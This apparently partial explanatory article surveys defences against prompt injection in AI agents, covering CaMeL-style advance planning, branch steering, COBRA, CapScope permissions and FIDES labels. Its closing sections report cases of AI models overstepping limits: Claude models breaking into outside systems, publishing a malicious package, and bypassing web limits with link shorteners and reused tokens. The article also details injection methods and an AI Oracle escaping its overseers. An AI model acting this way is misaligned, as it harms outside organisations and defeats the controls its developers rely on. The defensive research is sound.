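It also needs someone to mark which parts of each page are untrusted, because any untrusted text left unmarked reaches the agent directly. Nikolić and colleagues wrote 15 to 30 rules for each site they labelled by hand. They then asked a language model to write the rules from the page's structure, with all text removed so that it couldn't mislead the model. The model missed none of the kinds of untrusted element that people had marked on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab.

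Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, also have the model specify the format it expects before a tool returns a result, including limits such as an age between 0 and 120. A language model then extracts the data that fit. In tests on AgentDojo, their best versions kept average attack success below 1% but above zero. The formats can include text such as email addresses, and an attacker's address has the same format as anyone else's. When a task needs a long passage, the format excludes almost nothing, so they add a separate check for whether the passage makes a model call a tool.

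### Short-list answers from a powerful AI

The low-bandwidth Oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in 2017 also chooses its answers from a fixed list, but for a different reason. They assume the Oracle may be far more intelligent than its overseers and may try to escape their control, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. The overseers therefore allow only answers they believe to be safe, which in the extreme case are "yes" and "no".

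This requires that the Oracle affect the world only through its answers, and that every answer on the list be safe. For questions with too many possible answers to list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. It is hard to see how anyone could make that estimate for an AI more intelligent than themselves. Hu and colleagues measured how attack success rises with hint length, but only for one attack method against one model.

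The Oracle must also pursue only the reward for its next answer. An Oracle that planned further ahead could spread a dangerous message over several answers, just as two cooperating Oracles could. Training would have to produce this short-sightedness, because restricting its answers cannot. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who argued that isolating an Oracle gives little protection if its aims conflict with those of its users.

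Finally, the overseers have to avoid questions where naming an answer can make it correct, such as which company's shares will rise most. Suppose company A's shares are on course to rise by 5% and company B's by 4%. If being named adds half a percentage point, naming B brings it only to 4.5%, so A is the only correct answer. If being named adds two points, naming B brings it to 6%, above A's 5%. Naming A would also be correct, so the Oracle can choose whichever answer suits its own aims.

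## Plans written before the agent sees the screen

The agents in the previous section wait for a short answer about the untrusted data, then decide what to do next. An agent can instead make all its decisions before any model reads untrusted data. The privileged model, or planner, turns the user's request into a program, and an ordinary program called an interpreter runs it line by line. The quarantined model's answers go only to the interpreter, so the planner never sees them.

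In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL on this principle, extending Willison's two-model pattern. Its plans resemble programs in the language Python, according to Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who later adapted it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an article that Bob posted in a chat channel and send the summary to Alice. The plan might be:

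1. Read the messages in the channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model which link Bob posted.
3. Fetch the article at that link.
4. Ask the quarantined model for a summary.
5. Send the summary to Alice.

An instruction in the article to forward the user's private messages to a stranger would fail, because the plan has no step that forwards messages.

The design protects only against outside attackers, because a planner with harmful aims could write a harmful plan. But people can read the whole plan before it runs, which is impossible when an agent chooses each action as it goes.

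### A planner that cannot see the installed apps

Attackers can reach the planner through app descriptions as well as through documents and messages. Assistants usually choose from a list of installed apps, and each app's developer writes its description. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues) demonstrates an attack in which a taxi-fare app's description tells the planner to leave out a rival app. ACE's own planner never sees the list. It reads the user's request and invents the apps it needs, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text. A second model then looks for an installed app to fill each role. It judges each app separately, so one app's description cannot lower another's chances of being chosen.

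The interpreter also checks the type of each result. In one test, the malicious fare app returned a sentence telling the assistant to quote an inflated price for the rival app. The plan required a number, so the user saw the rival's real fare and an error in place of the malicious app's fare.

No attacker's app ran in any of 1,054 test cases from a standard set of prompt injections. The assistant called the intended app in about 84% of cases when GPT-4o did the planning, and in about 60% with two other models. The apps in that test were simple simulations, and nobody checked whether the final answers were correct.

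### Observe, verify, act

Foerster and colleagues applied CaMeL's principle to computer-use agents, which operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Planning for these agents is much harder than planning with structured tools, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer, whereas a tool for sending email always sends email. Ordinary computer-use agents look at the screen again after every action, but a planner that never sees the screen has no information about where a button is, or even whether a browser is open.

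It can, however, guess most of what might be on the screen and write instructions for each case. Foerster and colleagues had the planner build its programs from a repeated pattern of observing, verifying and acting. Suppose the user wants this month's weather forecast for Manchester. The website may or may not greet visitors with a banner asking them to accept cookies, so the plan includes these steps:

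1. **Observe.** A quarantined vision model describes the screen, or an ordinary program lists the page's text and buttons.
2. **Verify.** A quarantined model compares the description with a sentence the planner wrote in advance, saying that a cookie banner is visible. It returns true or false.
3. **Act.** If the answer is true, the interpreter asks the vision model where the "accept" button is and clicks there. If the answer is false, it goes straight on to the forecast.

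The planner never learns whether there was a banner. It wrote both branches beforehand, and the interpreter took one of them.

The answer in the second step carries one bit, while the position of the button carries about 21 bits, because a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million places to click.

### Forty branches in an average plan

Preparing for every likely screen makes the plans long. Foerster and colleagues compared average plans for computer use with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, where agents have structured tools.

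| Kind of plan | Lines of code | Tool calls | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured tools | 52 | 5 | 4 |
| Computer use, without observe-verify-act | 72 | 20 | 11 |
| Computer use, with observe-verify-act | 213 | 41 | 40 |

About half the steps in the longest plans were fallbacks that did not run. In plans that used structured tools, 79% of the branches depended only on values inside the plan, such as how many times a loop had run. In plans for working on a screen, most branches depended on what the agent found there.

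An agent that used the small vision model UI-TARS completed 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts when it had the shorter plans, and 35 when it had the longer ones. The shorter plans rarely included a way to recover, so a single wrong guess about the screen usually ended the attempt.

Much of the improvement came from general advice in the planner's instructions, such as how to handle cookie banners and find a website's own search box. One task, which started with drugs.com open, asked the agent to browse "the natural products database". A person would look for the database on that site, but the planner could not see the site. Without strong advice to stay on the page, it tended to search the web for other databases it knew from training.

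The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of vision model. Three very different vision models completed between 65% and 68% of the 60 tasks within five attempts. On a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 as planner, while the two weakest of the nine planners completed four.

### What the OSWorld results measure

Foerster and colleagues tested their design on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. A script can check most of the tasks. The researchers report that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves smaller models' performance by up to 19%.

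The 57% comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed in one attempt without protection. The protected agent completed 62 of them, but it had five attempts at each. It completed 31, or 28%, on the first attempt.

This way of scoring is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If every attempt has probability p of succeeding, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

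With p = 0.28 and k = 5, this gives about 81%. The actual figure was lower because tasks differ in difficulty, and the agent failed some of them every time.

Pass@k overstates how well an agent would do in practice because it assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt. OSWorld's scripts can do this, but a user at home has no such script. A failed attempt on a real computer may also have deleted a file or sent a message before the next one starts. Foerster and colleagues call the figure an upper bound. However, the comparison is biased against the protected agent in one respect, because it includes only tasks that the unprotected agent had completed and gives the protected agent no credit for completing any others.

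The 19% is a relative gain, from 24.4% of tasks with UI-TARS alone to 29.0% with the protected agent. The protected agent had three attempts at each task, while UI-TARS alone had one. Both figures also include 30 tasks that the script cannot check and that OSWorld counts as successes. Without those, UI-TARS alone completed 60 of 339 tasks, and the protected agent completed 51 in one attempt and 77 in three. GPT-5 also wrote the protected agent's plans, while UI-TARS alone had to do its own planning with 7 billion parameters.

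*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) reports less favourable results for Foerster's design, which completed 8.3% of 36 OSWorld tasks, compared with 58.3% for an unprotected agent. No attack succeeded against the design in the paper's other tests, but it often failed for mundane reasons, such as trying to click a link that was not clickable. Seip and colleagues were comparing it with their own system and used different planners and settings. Even so, the difference suggests that success depends heavily on how well the planner's instructions are tuned.

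The design uses fairly few tokens, 1.9 times as many as the unprotected agent. A variant based on FIDES, a system that calls the planner again at each step but hides untrusted values from it, completed about as many tasks with 30 times as many tokens.

### Control flow and data flow

A plan written in advance protects the program's control flow (which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions) but not its data flow (the values that go into those actions and conditions). In the chat example, the article cannot add a step to the plan, but it can change the summary that Alice receives.

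False data on a screen can change which steps of the plan the interpreter runs. An advertisement that looks like a cookie banner can make the condition "a cookie banner is visible" evaluate as true, and can then supply the position of the button. The interpreter clicks on the advertisement, which opens the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because false appearances lead the program down a branch that the plan permits but that is wrong for the situation.

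Narrowing the channel does not solve this. Seip and colleagues point out that a single bit can be enough to steer an agent into a harmful branch.

The damage an attacker can do depends on the plan, because the agent can't take an action that the plan doesn't include. An attacker can send the agent to the wrong website with one false answer about something nearly every plan looks for. To steal money, an attacker would need a user whose task already involves a payment and at least two false answers that fit together, such as one about the recipient and one about the button that confirms the transfer.

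The standard routines that made the plans more successful also make them easier to attack. An attacker who knows that almost every plan begins with a check for a cookie banner does not have to guess what the user asked for.

### Cross-checks on what the agent saw

CaMeL can also restrict which data each tool may receive. Foerster and colleagues left those rules out, because a rule about clicking means little when the effect of a click depends on the page. They tested two cross-checks instead. The first compares the vision model's answer with the structure of the web page, where an advertisement often carries a label. The second uses another company's model to check whether the answer makes sense given the screenshot.

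The first check detected six of ten fake cookie banners and raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks. The second detected five of ten in a more advanced version of the attack and raised false alarms on three of 17. One false alarm was about a spreadsheet cell, and the rest were about real cookie banners. These samples are small, but a check that misses about half the attacks and stops roughly one harmless task in five is not much use.

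In another attack, Foerster and colleagues altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model chose the wrong link elsewhere on the page and gave a plausible reason for its choice. Neither check caught this. The researchers had access to the model's weights, which made the attack easier to build. The full set of checks raised token use from 1.9 to 6.6 times that of an unprotected agent.

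### Limits on each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) describes COBRA, a defence that limits what each branch of a plan may do rather than trying to recognise false appearances. Before the plan runs, the planner sets which websites each branch may contact, which operations it may carry out there and which values it may send.

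COBRA then checks what a click causes instead of the click itself. When a click makes the browser send a request to a website, a trusted program intercepts the request and compares it with the limits for the current branch. If the branch allows a price of $40, the program blocks a request with a price of $80, whatever the screen showed. The program checks calls to structured tools in the same way. The permissions expire when the interpreter leaves the branch.

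Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of 101 tasks for branch steering. In the 74 attack cases that all the systems could run, attacks succeeded 65 times against Foerster's design and 67 times against an ordinary agent, so planning in advance gave almost no protection against this kind of attack. No attack succeeded against COBRA in those cases or in 125 others. When the researchers switched off the protection each case was meant to test, 174 of the 199 attacks succeeded. COBRA kept 97% of its usefulness on tasks without an attack, and blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 runs.

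The same team designed COBRA and the benchmark, whose groups of attacks correspond to COBRA's parts, so the zero is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. The quality of the limits also depends on how accurately the planner interprets the request. The researchers wrote the correct limits by hand for 30 cases. The planner's limits led to the right decisions in 28 of them, were too strict in one and allowed an unauthorised operation in the other.

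Precise limits require a list of the operations that a website offers, and few websites publish one. Without a list, COBRA can only control which websites the agent contacts. In a test on copies of GitLab and Reddit, COBRA without lists stopped all five attacks that involved another website but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already using. In one of the 14, the user had asked for a comment on a software issue, and the attack tried to add an access key to a project. With lists for both sites, COBRA stopped all 19 attacks. A program that drafts such lists found every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks.

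COBRA cannot check a value that never appears in a request. If an online shop's checkout sends only the item numbers, the total appears only on the screen, where an advertisement can imitate it. COBRA also cannot detect whether the text of a permitted comment is offensive, or inspect email that a desktop program sends without going through the web.

It also does not establish whether a branch's condition is true. If an important value or condition could come only from untrusted data, the planner is supposed to ask the user before starting. It did so in 20 of 22 test cases. In a follow-up with 11 tasks, the agent completed ten when simulated users typed in the missing value. When they told it to use the value already on file, it stopped safely every time and completed none of the tasks.

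### What blind planning costs

Zingrillo and colleagues provide a better estimate of how protection affects performance than Foerster's 57%, because they gave protected and unprotected agents the same model and the same five attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 184 of 361 tasks by itself and 140 with COBRA. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, completed 152 by itself and 92 with COBRA. The planner still failed to predict many of the screens its agent would encounter.

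Some repeated attempts are avoidable. The planner gets no feedback on why an attempt failed, so it can write five plans at once and merge them into one program with more fallbacks. With GPT-5 as planner and UI-TARS as the vision model, this raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105.

They also report that COBRA completed 36 of 86 tasks also used in Foerster's experiment, compared with 22 for the earlier design. This comparison is less even because the 22 matches Foerster's total for three attempts, whereas COBRA had five and could also use structured tools.

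Whether the loss is acceptable depends partly on how well models resist attacks unaided. Seip and colleagues tried ten difficult attacks on Anthropic's computer-use service with its usual safety filters on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, both emails from an address that resembled a colleague's. Ten attacks are too few to establish that Opus 5 is safe, and neither model is guaranteed to resist attacks.

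### When the steps arrive in the data

Planning ahead fails when the user's request leaves the choice of actions to someone else. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a user whose manager has forwarded a caterer's email about a staff event. The user tells the assistant to do whatever the email asks and to pay from the team's account. The email might ask for a payment, a reply, a guest list or something unexpected, and the planner cannot write a branch for every possibility. A single branch for "do what it asks" would let whoever wrote the email control the agent.

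*AutoDojo* (2026) divides requests by how much they leave open. A request to change an address may include the full new address. A request to pay the bill in a certain file specifies the action, but the amount and recipient must come from the file. A request to do everything on an online to-do list specifies no action. A plan written in advance can handle the first two kinds of request but not the third, and in the second a false bill could still misdirect the payment. *AutoDojo* reports that defences in general become less effective as requests leave more open.

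Researchers disagree about how common such tasks are, even within one benchmark. Of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, *Trident* counts 20 whose actions depend on the data. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only six that require the agent to change its plan partway through, and argue that having so few makes rigid defences look better than they are. They wrote 60 tasks that all require a change of plan. Each also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on these tasks, but they were hard for CaMeL by design, so they do not show how often a typical user would run into the problem.

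Foerster and colleagues think that many tasks only seem to depend on the data, because a good planner can list the possibilities. That is true of cookie banners, which come in a few forms, but not of the caterer's email.

Seip and colleagues let the planner see the trusted parts of the screen and choose its actions step by step. The planner can use an untrusted value only if it matches something from a trusted source. Suppose the user wants a software package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends termcolor. Before seeing this recommendation, the system works out from trusted sources which names would be acceptable, then an ordinary program checks whether termcolor is among them. An attacker can make the check fail but cannot get an arbitrary name through. With one of the two planners they tried, this system completed 86% of tasks in which an attack was mixed in with useful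 instructions, compared with 18.5% for Foerster's design and 95% for an unprotected agent. No attack on Seip's system succeeded. On the 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks it completed only 31%, partly because some required information that no trusted source could confirm.

*Trident* instead lets untrusted data change the plan, up to a fixed number of bits. Its planner can ask whether the caterer's email contains an invoice, which costs one bit, and which of three approved suppliers sent it, which costs log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 bits. The planner also learns whether each step worked, and the system charges a bit for that when the outcome could depend on hidden data. If the two budgets are β bits for answers and σ bits for this feedback, an attacker can choose among at most

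2^(β + σ)

different sequences of visible actions. With ten bits in total, that is 1,024. The bound does not make all of those sequences harmless, so *Trident* also checks every action against separate rules. In the example, the payment can go only to an account already on file. On a new benchmark of 45 tasks whose plans depend on untrusted content, it completed between 54% and 74% under attack, depending on the model.

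Neither system can safely carry out a request such as "Do what Jane's email says". *Trident* notes that no rule can always separate what the user wanted from what an attacker added, because the user never said what they wanted. Which of these tasks anyone can secure is the deepest open problem in the area, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The usual answer is to have the user approve each action, but an attacker can mislead the user too. Seip and colleagues have a model screen requests before the agent starts and send back any that are too vague. To make the request about Jane's email specific enough, the user would have to read the email first.

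## Tool calls checked against stored permissions

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix failing tests, often neither the developer nor a planner that hasn't seen the code can identify in advance which files need to change. The agent has to read the project and decide as it goes, so it may also read an attacker's instructions. A host program can limit what the agent does after reading such text instead of keeping the agent away from it. The agent requests each tool call, and the host runs it only if a stored permission covers it.

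### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its access rights for someone who lacks them. Suppose an office program writes reports and can change any file in the accounts folder. A clerk who is not allowed to access the payroll file asks for a report and tells the program to save it over that file. The program overwrites the payroll file because it has permission to write there and never checks whether the clerk does.

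*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes the same problem in coding agents. The program that carries out a model's tool calls acts with the developer's rights, but the model chooses the files and commands. An attacker who can influence the model, for example through a comment in the code, can therefore use those rights.

Operating systems limit this kind of damage by giving an untrusted program only the rights it needs (the principle of least privilege). Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) note in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that AI agents by default can call any tool at any time, even after reading an attacker's text.

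An older remedy for confused deputies combines the name of a thing with the right to use it. The clerk would have to give the office program an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants the right to change it. The clerk has no such token for the payroll file, so the trick would fail. Language models, however, refer to files by name, and anyone can write a name. CapScope, the system that Bouras and colleagues built, lets the model keep using names but stores the rights in a separate table that the model cannot read or change.

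### Three rules for permissions

Each entry in CapScope's table is a capability, or stored permission. It consists of a kind of action e and a test φ:

Cap[e, φ]

A capability consists of a kind of action (reading files, writing files or running commands) and a test of a tool call's details, such as whether a file is in the folder "src". It covers a call if the kind of action matches and the details pass the test.

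Three rules determine which capabilities an agent has and what it can do with them:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a language model receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and fixes it as a ceiling for the whole task.
2. When an agent delegates part of the work, it proposes permissions for the new agent. The host grants those that lie within the ceiling and drops the rest. It can narrow a permission for a folder to one file in that folder, but it cannot widen a permission for one file to the whole folder.
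3. Before every tool call, the host looks for a capability that covers it in the list belonging to the agent that made the call. If there is none, the host refuses.

Every action that runs therefore stays within limits the host set before any agent read the attacker's text. The exception is attacker text in a file name, because the predicting model receives file names as input. Bouras and colleagues did not test such attacks.

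The host has to interpret each request before comparing it with the table. A path can start in "src" and then lead out of it, so the host works out where the path leads. It also splits combined commands into their parts, so that permission to run the tests does not cover another command added to the end.

If an agent needs a permission it lacks, the host can ask the developer to approve that one addition, but the model cannot approve its own request.

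### A test runner reads a planted note

Suppose a developer asks agents to fix a program's login code. The ceiling allows agents to read the whole project, write in "src", and run both pytest, which runs the tests, and mypy, which checks types. The lead agent, or orchestrator, first assigns a runner, which only has to find out which tests fail. The runner may read the "tests" folder and run pytest, but do nothing else.

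An attacker has planted a file in the project that prints a note when the tests run. The note looks like an automatic message. It says that a signing key has changed and that a file in "src" needs the new value. The attacker knows this value and could use it to forge login tokens.

The runner reads a test file and runs pytest, both of which its permissions allow. It then acts on the note and tries to write the new key. The host blocks the attempt because the runner has no write permissions.

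CapScope can block the runner from making the change requested in the note because it gives permission to write in "src" only to the patcher, the agent that edits the code. A single list of permissions for the whole task would not have stopped the runner, because the repair itself requires writing in "src". A list of forbidden actions would not have stopped it either, because the change is to an ordinary source file.

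### The results of 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues tested four ways of handling permissions on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They hid an instruction in one of five places: the project's README, a file of instructions for agents called AGENTS.md, a file describing a reusable skill, a comment in the code, or the output of the tests. With three trials of each combination, this came to

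4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs,

or 75 for each way of handling permissions. The instruction was to run one of the project's own utilities or write to one of its files. The repair needed neither, and the action left a marker on the disk that showed whether it had run. The same model, Qwen3.5-flash, powered every agent.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
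| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One list of permissions for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| A separate list for each agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list, which blocked familiar dangers such as opening files that hold passwords, made almost no difference. Under CapScope, the model still often followed the injection, requesting the injected action in 34 runs, but the host refused the request in all but three of them.

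CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agents. Only two of its seven failures came directly from a ceiling that was too narrow, because the first step left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the runner found the correct repair, but the orchestrator never passed it to the patcher. In the remaining three, the tests passed, but the session reached its 15-minute limit. If those three count as successes, CapScope repaired 71 of the 75 projects.

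The average time more than doubled, partly because the model often repeated a request after the host refused it. The model did this in 27 of the 34 runs in which it requested the injected action. A developer watching the agent could have stopped it sooner.

These results come from one model and five easy repairs. The necessary permissions would be harder to predict from file names in a larger job, such as replacing a library throughout a program. The runs also tested only injected instructions to take an action directly, so they do not show how CapScope would perform against text designed to obtain a permission first.

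### How three attacks succeeded

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which accounted for 15 of CapScope's 75 runs. The orchestrator, which proposes permissions for the other agents, normally reads this file. But it also reads the README and the skill file, and no attack through those succeeded, so the orchestrator's role cannot fully explain the result. Agents also expect AGENTS.md to contain instructions. It was also the most effective place for an attack when all the agents shared one list of permissions, with 11 successes in 15 runs.

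Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still succeed, but don't match them to the three cases. The orchestrator may grant more than a job needs, such as permission to write to a whole folder instead of one file. Or the injected text may influence how the orchestrator describes the job, so that the new agent receives the permission the attacker wanted. The host can contribute to this mistake because it adds any permissions an agent's role normally requires that the orchestrator left out.

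In both cases, the final check works correctly but relies on a permission that the agent should not have had. Developers could lock each role's permissions before any agent reads a file so that injected text can't affect them, but more repairs would then probably fail for lack of a permission.

### What a permission does not cover

CapScope's test for writing a file checks the file's location but not what the agent writes in it. A patcher with permission to edit the login code can repair it or add a back door. Even if the permission covers only one file, the agent can write any text in it, so the channel has a very high capacity.

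The planted note can also reach the patcher indirectly. After the host refuses the runner's request, the runner may report to the orchestrator that the signing key needs to change. If the orchestrator accepts the report and passes the job to the patcher, the host will allow the change because the patcher has permission to make it. Separate permissions do not prevent this because they do not restrict what the runner reports.

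Permitted commands can run untrusted code. To test a program, pytest has to run the project's own files, so code that an attacker has planted there runs with the developer's rights, without making a tool call that the host could check. The host also ignores redirection, which sends a command's output to a file, so an agent without permission to write may still be able to change files. Bouras and colleagues leave both problems to a sandbox.

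CapScope also does not prevent an agent from leaking secrets. An agent that is allowed to read a settings file and write a public web page can copy a password from one to the other, because both calls are permitted. The limits on reading are incomplete, because the host always allows search commands such as grep, which can search folders that the agent is not allowed to open with its reading tool.

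### Labels that travel with data

To stop the password from reaching the web page, the host has to detect that the text being written contains a secret. Information-flow control makes this possible by attaching labels to data that follow it as it moves. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses an integrity label to record whether the data is trusted and a confidentiality label to record who may read it.

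Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read some meeting notes, while Ben, Carla and Dev may read a sales report. Only people who may read both may read a summary of the two:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

It is hard to tell which parts of the input a language model used, so FIDES labels the model's output as if it had used everything it read. If the model summarizes two documents and either one is untrusted, FIDES labels the summary untrusted too.

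Before a tool call runs, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy. For a payment, the policy might require that the choice of action and all its details come from trusted data. For a message, it might require that every recipient be allowed to read everything that went into the text. The policy can also set different rules for different parts of a call, such as requiring a trusted recipient but allowing the message to include text from a web search.

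These rules can make an agent nearly useless, because once it reads one untrusted email, everything it writes is untrusted and it can no longer make a payment. FIDES therefore puts untrusted values in sealed variables like those in Willison's design. It seals a value only when reading that value would change the label of the whole conversation, so the agent can still see trusted details, such as the date of a transaction.

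Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

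Averaged over the four groups, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without a policy and 42% with one, while FIDES completed 50% with the same policy. FIDES did worse on travel tasks because the policy allowed most of the necessary actions anyway, and GPT-4o made mistakes with the sealed variables. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger model o1 raised FIDES's score on those tasks from 41% to 68%.

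Some of the failures were intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is supposed to prevent.

Without a policy, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, which could still open its sealed variables and act on their contents. With the policy, AgentDojo counted three successes against FIDES. Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that none was a real success. AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful when the policy blocked the call or when the agent sent a harmless message that the policy allows.

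Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would let an attack through.

### Where labels fall short

An agent can make a bad decision even when its data is labeled correctly. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. It could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were in sealed variables. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The policy allowed this because the decision used only trusted data.

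Secrets can also leak through the agent's choice of action. In Dongol's example, an attacker learns one bit from whether a reply arrives. FIDES does not prevent this. A rule to prevent it would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

Confidentiality labels would fill one of CapScope's gaps by stopping an agent from copying a password to a public page. Integrity labels are harder to add to a coding agent. The patcher needs the test results, but these come from running untrusted code. A policy that allowed only trusted data to influence the source code would therefore block legitimate repairs along with malicious changes. A typed handoff, such as the number of the failing test, would let some repairs through but would leave out details that the patcher may need.

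### Two meanings of "capability"

Researchers use the word "capability" for both stored permissions and labels. In CapScope, a capability is an agent's right to perform some kind of action. In CaMeL, it is a tag on a value that records where the value came from and who may read it, so *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups CaMeL with FIDES as systems that use labels to control tool calls.

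The difference matters when, for example, an agent copies a password into a draft web page. The password's tag goes with it, so the host can refuse to publish the page. The agent's right to publish the page stays the same whether or not the draft contains a password. But a tag on the draft's contents doesn't establish whether the agent should be publishing anything, so the host should check both the tag and the right.

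### Checks outside the model

Neither kind of check works if an action can bypass it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and analysed the first three in detail. In each test, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the statement could not block its use.

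In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, but the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

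A restriction that depends on the model's own judgement would have failed here, and so would one of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event. When Anthropic tried this monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it concluded from the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated and that nobody was being harmed. The model's reasoning can't affect a check against stored permissions, because the host looks only at the requested action.

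Still, a list of permitted tools would not have been enough. The tests required the models to attack a target machine, so they needed broad rights to run commands, but nothing limited which machines those commands could reach. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But isolation can fail. Nine days before Anthropic's first disclosure, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

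Some tasks also require internet access, and for these the host would need narrower permissions, such as COBRA's limits on which websites an agent may contact and what it may do there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

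The host must also check where a request leads, not just how the model describes it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four further groups of cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

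A link shortener gives a web page a second address that forwards to the original. If a tool checks only the address it receives, it may approve the short link and then follow it to a page it would have blocked. CapScope avoids the equivalent problem with files by working out where a path leads before checking it. A web tool would have to do the same for every redirect.

A model that can read an access token may also be able to use it for something its developers never approved, because many tokens work for whoever presents them. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude reused some tokens in these cases. CapScope's permissions cannot leak this way because they stay in the host's table, but an agent with permission to read files may still find a token in a file.

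Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. If the isolation holds, it blocks both short links and reused tokens, but those evaluations can no longer show how a model behaves on live websites.
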